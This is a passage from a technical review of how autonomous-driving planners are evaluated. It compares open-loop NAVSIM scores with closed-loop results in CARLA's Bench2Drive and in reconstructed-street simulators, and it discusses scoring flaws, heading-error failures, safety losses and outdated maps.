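Bench2Drive is the most common closed-loop alternative, and BridgeGuard's results come from it. It runs in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine, where other vehicles respond to the car. *iPad* (2025) describes 220 test routes of about 150 metres, each with a safety-critical situation, so the whole test covers only about 33 km. Planners can train on Bench2Drive's data, which *AdaWM* (2025) describes as two million frames from 10,000 short clips, with 44 kinds of scenario and 23 weather conditions.

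The driving score averages over the $n$ routes. For each route, it multiplies the percentage completed, $RC_i$, by a penalty factor $p_{ij}$ for every infraction:

$$\text{DS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_j p_{ij}$$

The driving score multiplies route completion by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and by 0.7 for running a red light. A car that does both and finishes the route scores 42. A car that only hits a vehicle and finishes scores 60, more than the 50 for a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. The driving score is therefore no purer a measure of safety than the PDMS. The success rate counts both the car that scores 60 and the car that scores 50 as failures.

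Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners that report scores on both benchmarks. The rank correlation between PDMS and driving score is 0.90. They also correlated the sub-scores, which is the nearest thing to a test of failure rates:

| NAVSIM sub-score | Rank correlation with driving score | Without SafeDrive |
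|---|---|---|
| Ego progress | 0.83 | |
| Drivable-area compliance | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | 0.67 |

With eight planners, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither gate's correlation does. But the last column, calculated from their data, shows how much the correlations depend on one planner, SafeDrive. It scores best of the eight on collisions, drivable-area compliance and time to collision, but ranks fifth on Bench2Drive. Without it, drivable-area compliance predicts the closed-loop ranking very well.

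Wang and colleagues' explanation for SafeDrive's weaker Bench2Drive result, that its caution triggers penalties for slow driving, is doubtful. SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive, and the scoring protocol the paper uses reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the driving score. Training may matter more. Researchers usually train a planner separately for each benchmark, so its two scores often come from two different networks that share a design.

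Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo study that did measure closed-loop failure rates. Among planners with the same architecture, these rates followed a power law in the open-loop training loss, but the relationship did not hold across architectures. Open-loop results may therefore be useful for comparing a planner with a modified version of itself, although the study used the training loss and not the NAVSIM score.

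Bench2Drive has faults of its own. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that its standard controller can replace the planner's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it does so in more than half of all frames. They switched this off on a ten-route subset:

| Planner | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, planner's own steering |
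|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |

A dummy planner that ignored its sensors, held a constant speed and steered towards the route scored 48.6, nearly as high as the real planners. Ten routes is a small sample, but a fall from 53 to 20 is hard to dismiss. UniAD already ranks last among Wang and colleagues' eight planners, so correcting only its score would not change their rank correlation.

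The other weakness is CARLA's images, which a game engine renders from streets that 3D artists build by hand. Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of *LaWanle* because these images and the small number of scripted scenes let planners overfit. A planner that drives well in CARLA may still misread a real kerb in rain or low sun.

### Closed-loop tests in reconstructed streets

Newer simulators rebuild recorded streets in 3D and render realistic camera images from wherever the car goes. *LaWanle* tests planners on 269 ordinary turns in three of these simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran many of the same planners on 433 longer AlpaSim scenes and counted the scenes that scored zero because the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route. The same research group produced both papers and built one of the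 planners, Lao Siji.

| Planner | PDMS | AlpaSim scenes scored zero, of 433 | Turns passed, AlpaSim (%) | Turns passed, Odyssey (%) | Turns passed, HUGSIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 217 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 245 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 299 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 63 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 35 | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 349 | 4 | 9 | 57 |

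(UniAD's PDMS belongs to a separately trained version.)

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score in the table but failed half of the AlpaSim scenes. It left the road or its route in 140 of its 217 failures and hit something in front of it in 55. TOAD uses DrivoR's scorer to find safer plans. That scorer works very well on navtest but evidently does not keep a car on the road for long in an unfamiliar simulator.

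The change in the planners' order between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it appears. Garage and Lao Siji trained in AlpaSim, while the other planners were tested there with cameras and images they had not been trained on. None of the planners has this advantage on Odyssey, where the difference between garage and DrivoR is well within the uncertainty. Lao Siji leads on Odyssey, but its training recordings overlap with 68 of the 100 routes. The group reports the changed order as an observation and calculates no rank correlation.

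Results on turns are stronger evidence. On NAVSIM's turning scenes, DrivoR, WA-JEPA, AutoVLA and garage plan 86 to 95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. In closed loop they pass 9 to 68% under a more lenient rule, while replays of the human drives pass 88 to 100%. Image quality doesn't seem to be the cause, since the checks in *LaWanle* rule out rendering faults, as well as late turn commands and infrequent replanning. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and Lao Siji also pass 87 to 91% of straight stretches of the same length on Odyssey.

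Small heading errors inside the junction explain many of the failures. Gao and colleagues reran turns that a planner had passed, this time rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry. Rotation in the harmful direction, which differed between planners, made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, Lao Siji 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. They then reran failed turns, rotating each new plan by the car's current heading error, which was usually less than 2 degrees. With this change, 36 of 71 turns passed, compared with 3 when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction. NAVSIM v1 cannot detect this weakness because every plan starts from a human's heading.

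These simulators also measure safety imperfectly. HUGSIM inserts extra vehicles into 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers to hit the planner's car. A replay of the human's drive, which cannot react to other vehicles, scores 0.88 without the extra traffic and 0.15 with it. The 99 HUGSIM turns in *LaWanle* come from only 22 places, so most differences between planners in that column are uncertain.

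### Do the safety methods still work in closed loop?

*Lao Siji* tests a safety loss much like DriveSafer's, but uses the whole body of the car. The penalty is $\max(0,\;0.3\text{ m}-d)$, where $d$ is the planned clearance between the car's outline and the nearest road edge or road user. The planner first drives in the simulator, and the loss then corrects its plans at the positions the car reached.

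The benefit depended on what else the planner learned from. In most of the training, a program with the true map also supplied a path back to the lane whenever the planner drifted. With these paths, switching off the clearance loss on the remaining samples changed the AlpaSim score by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to detect. In an earlier version without these paths, adding samples with the clearance loss raised the score by 0.111, and most of this gain disappeared without the loss. A safety loss can therefore help in closed loop, at least when it acts on the planner's own mistakes, whereas DriveSafer applied its losses only to recorded scenes.

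Collisions were again harder to reduce through training than road departures. Lao Siji left the road or its route in 56 scenes before closed-loop training and 16 after, while collisions with something in front stayed at 15. A hand-written rule that limits speed behind a vehicle ahead was far more effective against these collisions, which numbered 76 without it.

Choosing among candidates has also been tested in closed loop, on a small scale. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* trained its ranking method only on open-loop quality, then used it in two simulators. In 280 dangerous scenarios, ReCogDrive-IL's success rate rose from 29.4% to 31.1%, a gain of about five scenarios. In AlpaSim, another planner left the road less often but collided slightly more often.

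A modest NAVSIM gain can also understate how much a method helps in closed-loop driving. *DriveMind* (2026) scores 81.0 on NAVSIM, three points below Transfuser. Its belief tracking, meant to stop the planner from committing too early, adds 2.8 points on NAVSIM but improves results substantially more on Bench2Drive, where an early mistake can affect the rest of the drive.

### When the map is wrong

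DriveSafer's map is unusually reliable on navtest, which contains no scenes where the human driver left the mapped road. Such scenes make up 3.0% of the unfiltered recordings, while the 294 road departures that DriveSafer avoided make up 2.4% of navtest. Outside the benchmark, the map could therefore conflict with acceptable driving about as often as the check prevented a departure on navtest. Many of these conflicts would be harmless because the car could choose a path further from the mapped edge, but the navtest results don't measure any harm the others would cause.

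In 12 of Odyssey's 113 turns, the recorded human drive leaves the mapped road, always by less than 0.8 m. A strict map check would have rejected all 12. *LaWanle* does not establish whether the error was in the map, the recorded position or the driving.

Planners without a detailed map can still depend on a route drawn from one. Gao and colleagues gave Lao Siji extra training in recovering from pushes, and it learned to rely on the route. Odyssey's route lies metres away from the lane at some corners, and Lao Siji passed only 2 of 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before this training. With a route that followed the lane accurately, it passed 11.

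Roadworks create a different problem because an old map still shows a closed lane as road. A check against that map would approve a plan that runs through the cones, whereas a camera-based scorer might detect the cones. *WorkIng* (2026) tests planners in highway work zones, but its closed-loop results come from the CARLA simulator because its real recordings cannot react to the car. Two end-to-end planners scored 0.65 and 0.63 in a single run over 85 routes, which is too close to rank them. The comparison does not measure how an outdated map would affect a system like DriveSafer. Errors in the car's estimated position would add to the map's errors.

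### From simulators to real cars

The failure counts for DriveSafer, FeaXDrive2 and GuidedWAM come from recorded scenes, and BridgeGuard's results come from a game engine, so none of these numbers were measured on a real vehicle. The correlation studies compare one simulation with another, so they don't show whether simulated results predict safety on real vehicles.

The group built Lao Siji from Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people use on real roads to keep their lane and follow the car ahead while they supervise. Before any retraining, Openpilot scored 82.0 on NAVSIM, below Transfuser, and failed 247 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. Both tests require turning at intersections, which Openpilot cannot do, so these scores are weak evidence of how safely it does the work it was built for.
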